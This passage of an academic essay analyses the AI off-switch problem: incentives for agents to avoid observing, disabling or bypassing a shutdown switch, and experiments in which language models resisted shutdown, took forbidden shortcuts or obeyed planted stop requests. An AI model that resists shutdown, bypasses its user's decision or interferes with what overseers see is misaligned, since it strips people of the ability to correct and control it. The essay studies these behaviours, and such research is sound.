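Good's theorem also assumes that the state of the world is independent of whether the agent looks and how it acts. The simplest violation is causal. If the foreman takes an inspection of the switch as a sign of trouble and responds by pressing the switch, a robot with c = 2 has an obvious reason not to inspect it.

Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) and Maher (1990) studied less obvious violations, in which an act is evidence for a state without causing it. Suppose shouting in the yard makes the foreman more likely to press the switch and the robot more likely to look up. Looking up has no effect on the foreman, but the chance of a press is 30% on days when the robot looks up and 5% on days when it doesn't, or 10% overall.

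Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it. With c = 2, looking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and working without looking is worth 9.5. The evidential robot therefore doesn't look, even though looking wouldn't cause a press. With c = 10, a press is no longer bad news, so the robot looks.

Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, so a causal robot with c = 2 looks. But Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory*, shows that this theory may also advise against a free observation. Suppose c = 10 and the lamp is right 80% of the time, so the robot would normally ignore it. Once the robot has looked, it treats having looked as evidence and raises its probability of a press to 30%. A lit lamp then raises that probability to 63%, so the robot stops. Before looking, however,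 it still puts the probability at 10%, which makes following the lamp worth 8 and working without looking worth 9, so it refuses to look. Maher adds that causal decision theory never gives this advice to an agent that can control its future choices. A robot that could commit now to ignoring the lamp would lose nothing by seeing it.

### Switches that nobody mentions to the agent

Some safety designs depend on the agent not getting information about its switch. The simplest is not to tell the agent that the switch exists. An agent that assigns zero probability to the switch being pressed has no reason to disable it. But it also has no reason to watch the lamp or mend the cable, so the engineers lose any help its uncertainty would have given them.

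The usual objection is that a capable agent will find out about the switch, perhaps from the wiring, a manual or seeing another robot stop. A free search can't lower the expected utility of an agent that satisfies Good's assumptions, and it may raise it. Suppose a press would leave the robot with nothing, the robot thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden switch, and the foreman would use such a switch on one day in ten. If the robot found the switch, disabling it would lose the robot 0.5 but save an expected 1, for a net gain of 0.5. Searching is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the robot, and the engineers may not notice when it finds the switch.

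The engineers then need to keep the switch secret only if the robot would tamper with a switch it knew about. Even in that case, secrecy only delays the problem until the robot finds out, though a delay may be enough for a short job or a back-up switch.

Engineers could also let the robot know about the switch but make it hard to work out whether the switch is live. Before the robot starts, a program draws a random number from an enormous range and leaves the switch dead only if the number is zero. The robot receives the number in a scrambled form that takes heavy computation to undo. If the number is zero, the robot has its normal utility. Otherwise it can get only a tiny amount, most of it by doing nothing. The switch is almost certainly live, but the robot has so little to gain in that case that it plans as though the switch were dead. It doesn't unscramble the number because that would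 use up time it could spend on its work.

This stops working if the robot has computing power to spare. It would then unscramble the number, discover that the switch was live and stop work, which is safe but useless. Before stopping, it might also build a helper to do its original job. And because the robot plans for a world where the foreman presses the switch and nothing happens, it again has a reason to hide his crowbar.

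### Is refusal a defect?

Some refusals clearly come from bad reasoning. Good's theorem requires that the possible results of looking don't overlap. Suppose the switch is a lever with three equally likely positions, and the middle one means "stop". The robot's camera identifies the middle position exactly. When the lever is at either end, the image is blurred and rules out only the opposite end. If the robot considers only which positions the image rules out, it will always be at least 50% sure that the lever is in the middle. With c = 11 it would always stop after looking, which is worth about 3.7, while working without looking is worth 6.7. The robot is right not to look, given how it would reason afterwards, but it would do better to notice that a blurred image never comes from the middle position.

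Refusals that come from caution are more controversial. Wakker counts aversion to information against theories that violate independence. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who knew of only one theory in which an agent never pays to avoid free data, the ordinary theory with a single, precise probability function. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains against Pettigrew and Briggs that agents who use risk-weighted expected utility are rational too. Neth replies to critics of such theories that expected utility theory has the same consequence once the agent doubts its own updating. This seems right, and it means that engineers can't rule out refusal just by building an expected utility maximiser.

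In nearly all of these cases, the agent refuses because of what it expects to do after looking. The agent with the lottery ticket knows that it would switch, and Ann fears that she would bet recklessly. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that an agent which makes a plan and sticks to it needn't refuse, because it can plan to choose as it would have without looking. An agent that could commit in advance to stopping if the switch was down, and to working otherwise, would have little reason to look away. Ann also doubts whether she would keep to such a plan, so she needs a safeguard outside her own reasoning. One exception is the evidential robot, which avoids looking because of what the act of looking would indicate.

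Designers could avoid building agents that are risk-averse or have imprecise probabilities. Neth counts this as a loss, because many people have these attitudes and may want machines that share them. A clear view of the switch would also remove the problem at the depot, where nothing else about the world affects the payoff.

An agent's doubt about its own reasoning is harder to remove. Neth expects real systems to approximate exact updating at best, because both exact updating and approximating it are NP-hard in general. A sufficiently advanced agent would also realise that it is a physical system that can malfunction. Engineers wouldn't want to train this doubt away, since an agent that is sure of its own reasoning gains less from having people catch its mistakes.

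The computational argument seems weaker for a plain switch than for the question of what a press means. The hardness results concern large networks of related variables, unlike the problem of reading a lever with two positions. An agent's doubt about its ability to read the lever could be tiny, although for a switch that people rarely press it would have to be. Engineers would also struggle to measure that doubt. As Neth acknowledges, nothing in the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

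## What changes when the human and the agent see different things?

In the off-switch game, Alice knew everything about the hotel that mattered to her, so Rob had nothing to tell her. But an agent often knows things its user doesn't. It may have read the code it is about to run, or examined a shelf she can't see. She must then decide without those facts whether to press the switch, and the agent may serve her better by acting without asking her.

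### A game with two partial views

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extend the off-switch game to cover this. Their version has one round:

1. Chance picks a state of the world, with probabilities that both players know.
2. The human and the agent each make a private observation, which may reveal only part of the state.
3. The agent acts, stops or defers to the human, just as Rob could.

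Both players get the same payoff, which depends only on the state and on whether the action goes ahead, not on whether the human approved it or the agent took it without asking. In the examples below, the payoff is 0 if the action doesn't go ahead.

A policy is a rule for what a player does after each possible observation. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff. They therefore assume that the players coordinate as well as possible, given that neither sees what the other sees.

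Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant has some code for the job, which is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. She knows only the version and the assistant knows only the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

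| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always asks before running anything. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 to the user on average, so she presses the switch. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

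The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is higher than under any other pair of policies.

Asking about legacy code is a mistake because the user would stop it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking would be worth −0.5 on average, while running the code without asking is worth 1. The user could reverse her rule to suit legacy code, but then the pair would get nothing from modern code, whatever the assistant did, and at most 0.75 overall.

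So the assistant has a reason to bypass the user even though she is rational and wants exactly what it wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts this game and gives its agent a utility for deferring that takes priority over the task. That agent would ask about both kinds of code, and its user would get 1 instead of 1.75.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the finding as private information leading even aligned agents to resist shutdown. If the user would otherwise decide by the rule above, an assistant with legacy code would give up to 1.5 to stop her from deciding. This is a control incentive like any other, though "resist" sounds too strong for an assistant that runs some harmless code without permission.

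### When one player knows everything the other knows

The assistant no longer has a reason to bypass the user if it has no information that she lacks. Suppose it can't read the code and can only guess the version number from a blurred photograph of her screen. What it sees then depends on the state only through what she sees, so its observation is a garbled copy of hers, with noise added.

By Proposition 4.3 of the paper, any such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always defers. The human can achieve alone, with her original observation, anything the two of them could achieve with the help of the agent's blurred copy, so leaving the whole decision to her loses nothing. She only has to know as much about the state as the agent does, not the full state.

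The proposition also holds with the roles reversed. If the human's observation is a garbled copy of the agent's, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never defers. The human's observation includes whatever she privately knows about her own preferences, so the agent would need that information too, and cameras alone can't provide it. An agent that did have it would be much like one that has fully updated on what people want, and would have nothing to learn from her pressing the off-switch.

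Garber and colleagues also prove a version that applies case by case. Even if an agent sometimes has private information, it can defer without loss whenever it can tell that the human knows what it has observed.

### Better information never lowers the best payoff

Between these extremes, each player knows something the other doesn't. The pair's best achievable payoff never falls when either player learns more (Theorem 4.7), because a player who sees more can always add noise to the new observation and behave as before. This result extends Good's theorem from one decision-maker to two with a common goal. Garber and colleagues derive it from a 2010 result by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya.

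In the theorem, one arrangement is more informative than another if adding noise to each player's observation separately would turn the first into the second. The noise may use a shared source of chance, such as a coin that both players see. Conversely, if an arrangement isn't more informative than another in this sense, the pair would do worse with it than with the other in at least one game.

The human and the agent can do worse when each sees part of the evidence separately than when the human gets one message that depends on all of it. Suppose an action is worth 2 if two coins land differently and −1 if they land the same way. If the human sees one coin and the agent sees the other, the best they can average is 0.75. If the agent sees nothing and somebody tells the human only whether the coins match, they average 1. They do better even though neither knows how either coin landed, because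 the message combines two facts that neither player could have combined alone.

### A better-informed human, and an agent that asks less

Garber and colleagues show that an agent may defer less as the human learns more. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B. As before, only the assistant sees the code's type.

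| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 2, she approves. If it is a 1, the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she presses the switch. The assistant does best by asking about both types, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the whole number. She still approves on version 2.0, which leaves four possible rules for the other two versions:

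| Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | The assistant's best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Ask about both types, or run both | 0.5 |
| Approve | Stop | Ask about A, run B | 0.83 |
| Stop | Approve | Run A, ask about B | 1.33 |
| Stop | Stop | Ask about both types | 1 |

In the best pair of policies, shown in the third row, the assistant runs type A code without asking. The extra digit lets the user make the right decision about type B every time. She stops it on version 1.0, where it would lose 5, and approves it on version 1.1, where it gains 3. The same decisions are wrong for type A on both versions. Asking about type A is now worth 0.33 on average, down from 1 when she could see only the first digit and stopped the code on both older versions. Running type A without asking is worth 0.67.

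None of this conflicts with Theorem 4.7, which is about the payoff, not who makes the decision. The payoff rose from 1 to 1.33, as the theorem allows. New information gives the players new ways to choose the states in which the code runs, and the best of these may require the agent to ask more or less often.

An engineer who wants the assistant to ask every time can still let the user see the whole version number. If the assistant always asks, the expected payoff is then 7/6, or about 1.17. That is less than the 1.33 they could get, but more than the 1 they got when the user could see only one digit.

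Making the agent less informed can also backfire. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An assistant that can count the bugs asks before fixing them when there are few or some, and fixes them without asking when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. An expert who refused help whenever there were some or many bugs would avoid a loss of 1 but give up a gain of 2, so the assistant doesn't give her the chance to refuse. The expected payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

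### Letting them talk

The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell the human what it has seen. Garber and colleagues add a round in which both players send messages at the same time, without penalty, before the agent chooses. Allowing more possible messages never lowers the best payoff the players can achieve, because they can ignore the extra ones.

If the agent can report its whole observation, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant needs only one word to tell the user whether the code is legacy or modern. She can then approve the code exactly when it will work, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If only the user can send a message, she can report her version number and the expected payoff is the same, but the assistant then has no need to defer to her.

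A channel that can carry only part of what the agent knows may reduce deference. In one of the paper's examples, with simpler numbers, the assistant sees X, Y or Z, the user sees 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the assistant does best by always asking. The user approves only if she sees 4, and the expected payoff is 2.5. With two messages, the assistant can ask when it sees X or Y, tell the user which one it saw, and go ahead without asking when it sees Z. This raises the payoff to 3.25. With three messages, it can report everything it sees, so it goes back to always asking, and the payoff rises to about 3.42. In the paper's version, Z can be made arbitrarily likely, so one additional message can take the agent from always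 asking to almost never asking.

With these payoffs, the pair could also reach 3.25 if the assistant always asked and used a single message for both Y and Z, so the example shows only that the assistant may stop asking. Raising the 1 in the table to 1.5 breaks the tie and makes not asking about Z strictly better.

Restricting what the human can say may also reduce deference. In another example, a user sends one of two messages to tell her assistant roughly what situation she is in, and the assistant then makes proposals that would otherwise be too risky. Without the message, it switches itself off after four of its five possible observations and asks only after the fifth.

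### What the question itself reveals

An assistant can also convey information just by asking. In the File Deletion Game, the best policy is to ask only about modern code, so a user who knows the policy can tell from the question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication.

People may not draw such inferences, so the paper also considers a human who decides only by what she sees and infers nothing from being asked. The results about asking less still hold, because the same policies are best in both the operating-system and bug-fixing examples. But Theorem 4.7 fails, because this human may do worse when she knows more.

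Suppose the human can be in one of three equally likely situations, and in each the assistant is equally likely to see A or B. In the first situation, the action gains 1. In the second, it gains 2 if the assistant sees A and loses 3 if it sees B. In the third, it loses 4. If she can tell all three apart, she approves only in the first, and the expected payoff is 0.33. If she can recognise only the third, she approves in the other two. The assistant then asks for approval when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, which raises the expected payoff to 0.5. The assistant would therefore give up some payoff to keep her from telling the first two situations apart, because she is better off when she can't.

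*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies this kind of motive more generally and finds three incentives for an assistant that shares the human's goals to interfere with what she observes. It also proves that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. So the assistant wouldn't need to interfere if both players could settle on that pair.

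*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which asking the human doesn't help because she infers nothing from being asked. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. The job is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket has given way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket has given way, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance at 30%. She therefore values the job at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead and will probably bring down the stack.

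If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is dangerous, the question would be enough to make her stop the robot, whatever her initial estimate of the danger. Without this understanding, she intervenes only if she already puts the chance of danger above about 34%. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that it has an operator who would mind the damage, but asking would still be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 to it.

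Part of the failure arises because in Tong's model the robot can only go ahead or ask, whereas the agent in the game of Garber and colleagues can also switch itself off. With that option, a robot that had seen the bracket could have avoided the damage without persuading anyone. Tong also shows that the problem can fade over repeated rounds, because the operator learns from the accidents. The robot may even ask when it expects her to ignore the question, so that she takes the next one seriously.

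### What the human has to know

In all these games, the switch works and the agent sees at once whether the human has pressed it. The agent may still prefer that she had no say, because the value of her decision depends on what she knew when she made it.

In the File Deletion Game, this is how much the assistant gains by deferring to the human instead of taking the better of its other two options. If the number is negative, its size is how much the assistant would give up to avoid her decision.

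| The assistant sees | The user knows only the version | The user also knows the type of code |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Modern code | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Telling the user about the code changes the sign in the first row. A better signal from the switch would not, because the signal carries her decision to the assistant and gives her no information about the code. She is already vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, which requires only that she stop the code whenever she expects it to do harm, as she does on version 1.0.

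The assistant therefore has a reason to maintain both the channel that carries her decision to it and the channel that carries what it has seen to her. In this game, being able to send her one word raises the best payoff from 1.75 to 2, so the assistant would give up as much as 0.25 on average for that ability. Engineers who want the assistant to keep deferring should prioritize showing her the facts its proposal depends on, because in the three-version example the assistant asked less when she knew more about her own situation.

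This condition applies to agents that value a press as evidence about what would be best. But the depot robot's payoff depended only on the press. With c = 10, it would stop whether the foreman had inspected every box or pressed the switch without looking.

### What a common payoff leaves out

Because the two players share a payoff, an agent that bypasses the human in these games does so for her benefit, at least as the payoff measures it. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. For example, she may object to software running on her computer without permission. The model leaves this out, since an action has the same payoff whether or not she approved it. If her objection lowered the payoff of an unauthorised run by more than 1, the assistant would do better to switch itself off when it saw legacy code than to run it. It still wouldn't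 ask her, because her answers about legacy code would be as wrong as before.

The model also assumes that asking is free, and Tong's robot shows that this can matter. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the original off-switch game need this assumption. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human send the message and considers how the cost of sending it changes the best strategy. Garber and colleagues built their examples to show what is possible, so how often situations like the File Deletion Game arise in practice is also an open question.

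The largest omission is an agent that wants something different from what the human wants. Earlier research, reviewed in *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014), found that more information benefits everyone in games where all players get the same payoff as each other in every outcome. This is true of only some other games.

Suppose the assistant in the File Deletion Game gets 1 whenever its code runs, whether or not the code works, and can't bypass the switch. If the user doesn't know her version number, the code is worth 0.5 to her on average, so she always approves it and the assistant gets 1. If she learns the number, she stops the code on version 1.0. Her expected payoff rises to 1, while the assistant's falls to 0.5. The assistant would therefore give up as much as half its payoff to keep her from learning the number, even though the switch works perfectly.

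## Do present AI systems treat the off-switch as information?

We can calculate what Rob and the depot robot will do about a switch because their payoffs are specified. Language models, which run chatbots and coding assistants, have no such list of payoffs, so researchers study how they treat a shutdown by varying what they tell a model about it and recording whether the model stops.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

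Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get each problem, and partway through the list it received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's summary of the study, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

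When the researchers told the three models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was also told to shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown ahead of every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describe a similar test that Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran in July 2025, after early reports of these results. They used a stricter count, under which a model complied only if it asked for the next problem immediately. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

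| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

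OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in tests of 500 runs. Even full compliance over 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers say that more runs might reveal exceptions.

Thorstad credits the improvement to telling the models how to shut down, and says that giving them the reason for the shutdown worked too. The experiment doesn't isolate either effect. The instruction that produced full compliance explained how to comply and also gave shutdown priority over the task. The researchers then added the warning about replacement to that instruction, to see whether a threat would bring the resistance back. The resistance didn't return, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive, but not evidence that explaining a shutdown makes a model accept it.

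Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was often unsure what the shutdown message meant. Without advance notice, the reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply. With advance notice, Gemini failed less often, but the same possibility came up in 89% of the failures. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compares Gemini's position to that of an escape-room player who finds the key to the next door and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early. The player might well conclude that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

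### Unclear instructions, or a drive to finish

A model that keeps working may have misunderstood which of two instructions the user cares about more, or it may have understood the request and given the task more weight. Some of the results fit both explanations. For example, when the shutdown comes after the last problem, the model has no conflict between the instructions to resolve and no work left to finish.

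The effect of clearer instructions favours the first reading, but less decisively than it may seem. A commenter on the post argued that the models may recognise that staying on would help with the task, but give explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that the models were trying to follow instructions and that a shutdown would interrupt this particular task, which together explained everything the researchers had seen. Both agreed that the models were pursuing the task they had been given, but they disagreed about whether this is evidence of a more general danger.

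Grok 4's resistance is harder to explain by unclear instructions, since it resisted in 67% of runs even after the researchers had addressed the conflict directly. But small differences in wording matter a great deal here. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the clarified instructions from the earlier experiments in their own test, these also worked less well than the instructions they had written themselves.

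Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (May 2026) varied the two factors separately in *Instrumental Choices*, which tested ten models on seven computer tasks. Every task had an official way to finish and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most conditions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. These rates cover all seven tasks, and only some of the shortcuts involved avoiding a shutdown.

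The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the rules were clear and the official route was open. Making the rules vague raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points. Keeping the rules clear but blocking the official route raised it by 15.7 points, to 37 of 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. So a drive to finish the task can lead some models to break a clear rule, mainly when they have no permitted way to succeed.

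In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck cut this to 4 of 18. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain most of the resistance in the maths test, and a drive to finish explains some of what remains when the rules are clear.

### A stop request that the model can check

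A model may also doubt that a stop request comes from someone entitled to make it, because an attacker could have planted the text. *ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, lets models check. It cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a stop request and records what the model under test does next. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a free check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator.

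Seven models each faced six versions of the request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, which makes 63,000 tests. The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Models gave what the paper calls non-compliant responses (postponing, refusing or carrying on working) in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

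The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, and planted 32 false stop requests in files and data that each model read during its work. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Non-compliant, with check | No stop registered, with check | No stop registered, without check | Made a successful check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 63.2% | 0 of 32 |
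| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 29.6% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 27.2% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 32.8% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 83.6% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 6.9% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 83.1% | 1 of 32 |

The paper's two figures for Qwen, 11.7% with the check and 47.5% without it, aren't comparable, because only the second includes replies that neither stopped nor did any work. If we count every failure to register a stop, Qwen fails 26.1% of the time with the check and 47.5% without it, while DeepSeek does much better without it. The check still seems to help the other six models, although the runs without it also lacked any mention of a trusted operator.

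The planted requests are like false alarms from the depot robot's lamp. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely missed a genuine request but stopped for most of the planted ones, while Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek did fairly well both at stopping for genuine requests and at ignoring planted ones.

The closest any model in these experiments came to looking at its switch was asking for the signature check. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom asked and nearly always stopped, which is what the value of information predicts, because a check is worth nothing to an agent that would stop whatever the result. Qwen's behaviour fits the prediction less well. In 38.6% of all non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few came after a check. An agent that would obey a genuine request, but doubts that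 this one is genuine, should take a free check. Either Qwen would have carried on even if the request had proved genuine, or it failed to see what the check was for.

Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 usually checked and then stopped. They may have checked to learn the answer, or only because every request included a reminder that they could.

Models didn't always stop after a successful check. On SWE-chat, Qwen was non-compliant in 5.4% of the tests where it had confirmed the signature. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. Cases like this are the best evidence for a drive to finish, since the model had no reason left to doubt the request. But some non-compliant responses seem to be misunderstandings. In 18.5% of those on SWE-chat that the researchers could classify, the model accepted the shutdown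 in words and then chose "postpone".

Compliance also seemed to depend on what the request said about the work. Non-compliance was lowest in all three collections, between 0.3% and 1.1%, when the request said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the changes. On SWE-bench, non-compliance was highest, at 1.5%, when the request warned that the model had nearly exhausted its budget, and some models treated this warning as a reason to hurry. These differences are what we would expect if models treat a stop request partly as information about whether their work is still wanted, but they are only suggestive because the requests differed in other ways too.

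A smaller test ran nineteen models on SWE-bench, with one plain stop request and no check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in all 50 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% and Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%. Neither this test nor the main one let a model prevent a request, so a model that would talk its operator out of making one could still score perfectly. The tasks were ordinary coding work, so the results have little bearing on Thorstad's argument that a request can warn an agent of catastrophe.

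### What a model gives up to avoid a shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, November 2025) tested whether models would give up points to avoid a shutdown, but not whether they would give up points for information about one. Eight models played a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 points, with the stated goal of scoring as many as possible. Choosing 3 would also bring a shutdown, which the researchers ranked from 0 to 10, with 0 meaning none. A model could therefore avoid the shutdown by giving up one point. The researchers ran each model 50 times at each rank.

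Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave up the point to avoid shutdown, even at rank 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to do so at about rank 3, and GPT-5 mostly took the 3 points at every rank. Claude Opus 4.1's choices didn't vary with rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied every time under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clarified instructions, so a model that accepts shutdown when told to may still avoid it without that instruction.

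The study covered six kinds of consequence, including deletion and human oversight. Over half of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed no detectable trade-off, and many others changed erratically as the rank rose, so these models may not make stable trade-offs of any kind.

### A test of what the signal is worth

These experiments all measured compliance or avoidance, not what a model would give up to learn whether somebody had pressed its switch.

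Researchers have studied such trade-offs with other kinds of information. In a January 2026 paper also called *Value of information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues have an agent ask its user a question only when the expected gain outweighs the burden of interrupting. This did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives agents estimated probabilities to help them decide whether to keep exploring or commit to an answer, and this improved their decisions. Both methods supply part of the reasoning, so they don't show how a model would treat its off-switch without help.

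A test for the switch could give a model many short shifts with the depot robot's payoffs, 10 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Before each shift the model could buy a status check. The experimenters would vary its price, the probability of a press and the probability that the check is right. An expected utility maximiser would pay at most the following:

| Probability of a press | Check right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time | Always right |
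|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rows for 10% and 90% are the same because the model's best guess is equally good in both. A model that bought more checks just because a press was more likely would pay more at 90%, so comparing these rows would show whether a model responds to the value of the information or only to the probability of a press.

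A model might value stopping at more than the 10 given in its instructions, since its training may have rewarded obedience much more strongly. The experimenters could estimate the true value, c, from shifts that offered no check. If the model changed from working to stopping when the probability of a press reached 20%, then 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × c, so c would be 40. A perfect check at a 10% chance of a press should then be worth 4 to the model instead of 1. Because this prediction doesn't depend on what the model has bought, the experimenters could test it against the model's purchases.

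The test would need some further controls:

- The check should report only a press that has already happened and that the model can't undo. Otherwise the model might buy it as advance warning, in order to prevent the press.
- In some shifts, a press should make no difference to the payoffs. A model that still paid for the check would be paying out of habit, or because it took the offer as a hint.
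- Other shifts should replace the switch with an unrelated fact, such as whether a customer has cancelled an order, and keep the numbers the same. A model that paid less to learn about its switch than about the order might be avoiding the information.
- The price should come out of something the model needs for its work, such as a limited number of commands, because points may mean little to it.

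It would also be hard to keep the model from recognising the test. When *ShutdownMod* had two other models judge how likely its transcripts were to be from an evaluation, they gave average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the real developers' sessions. A prompt full of probabilities and prices would probably score near the top of that range. The experimenters could instead let the model work out the chance of a press from a log of earlier shifts, and the reliability of the check from its past readings. They would then have to ask the model for its estimates in separate runs, to distinguish a model that undervalues the information from one that has misread the log.
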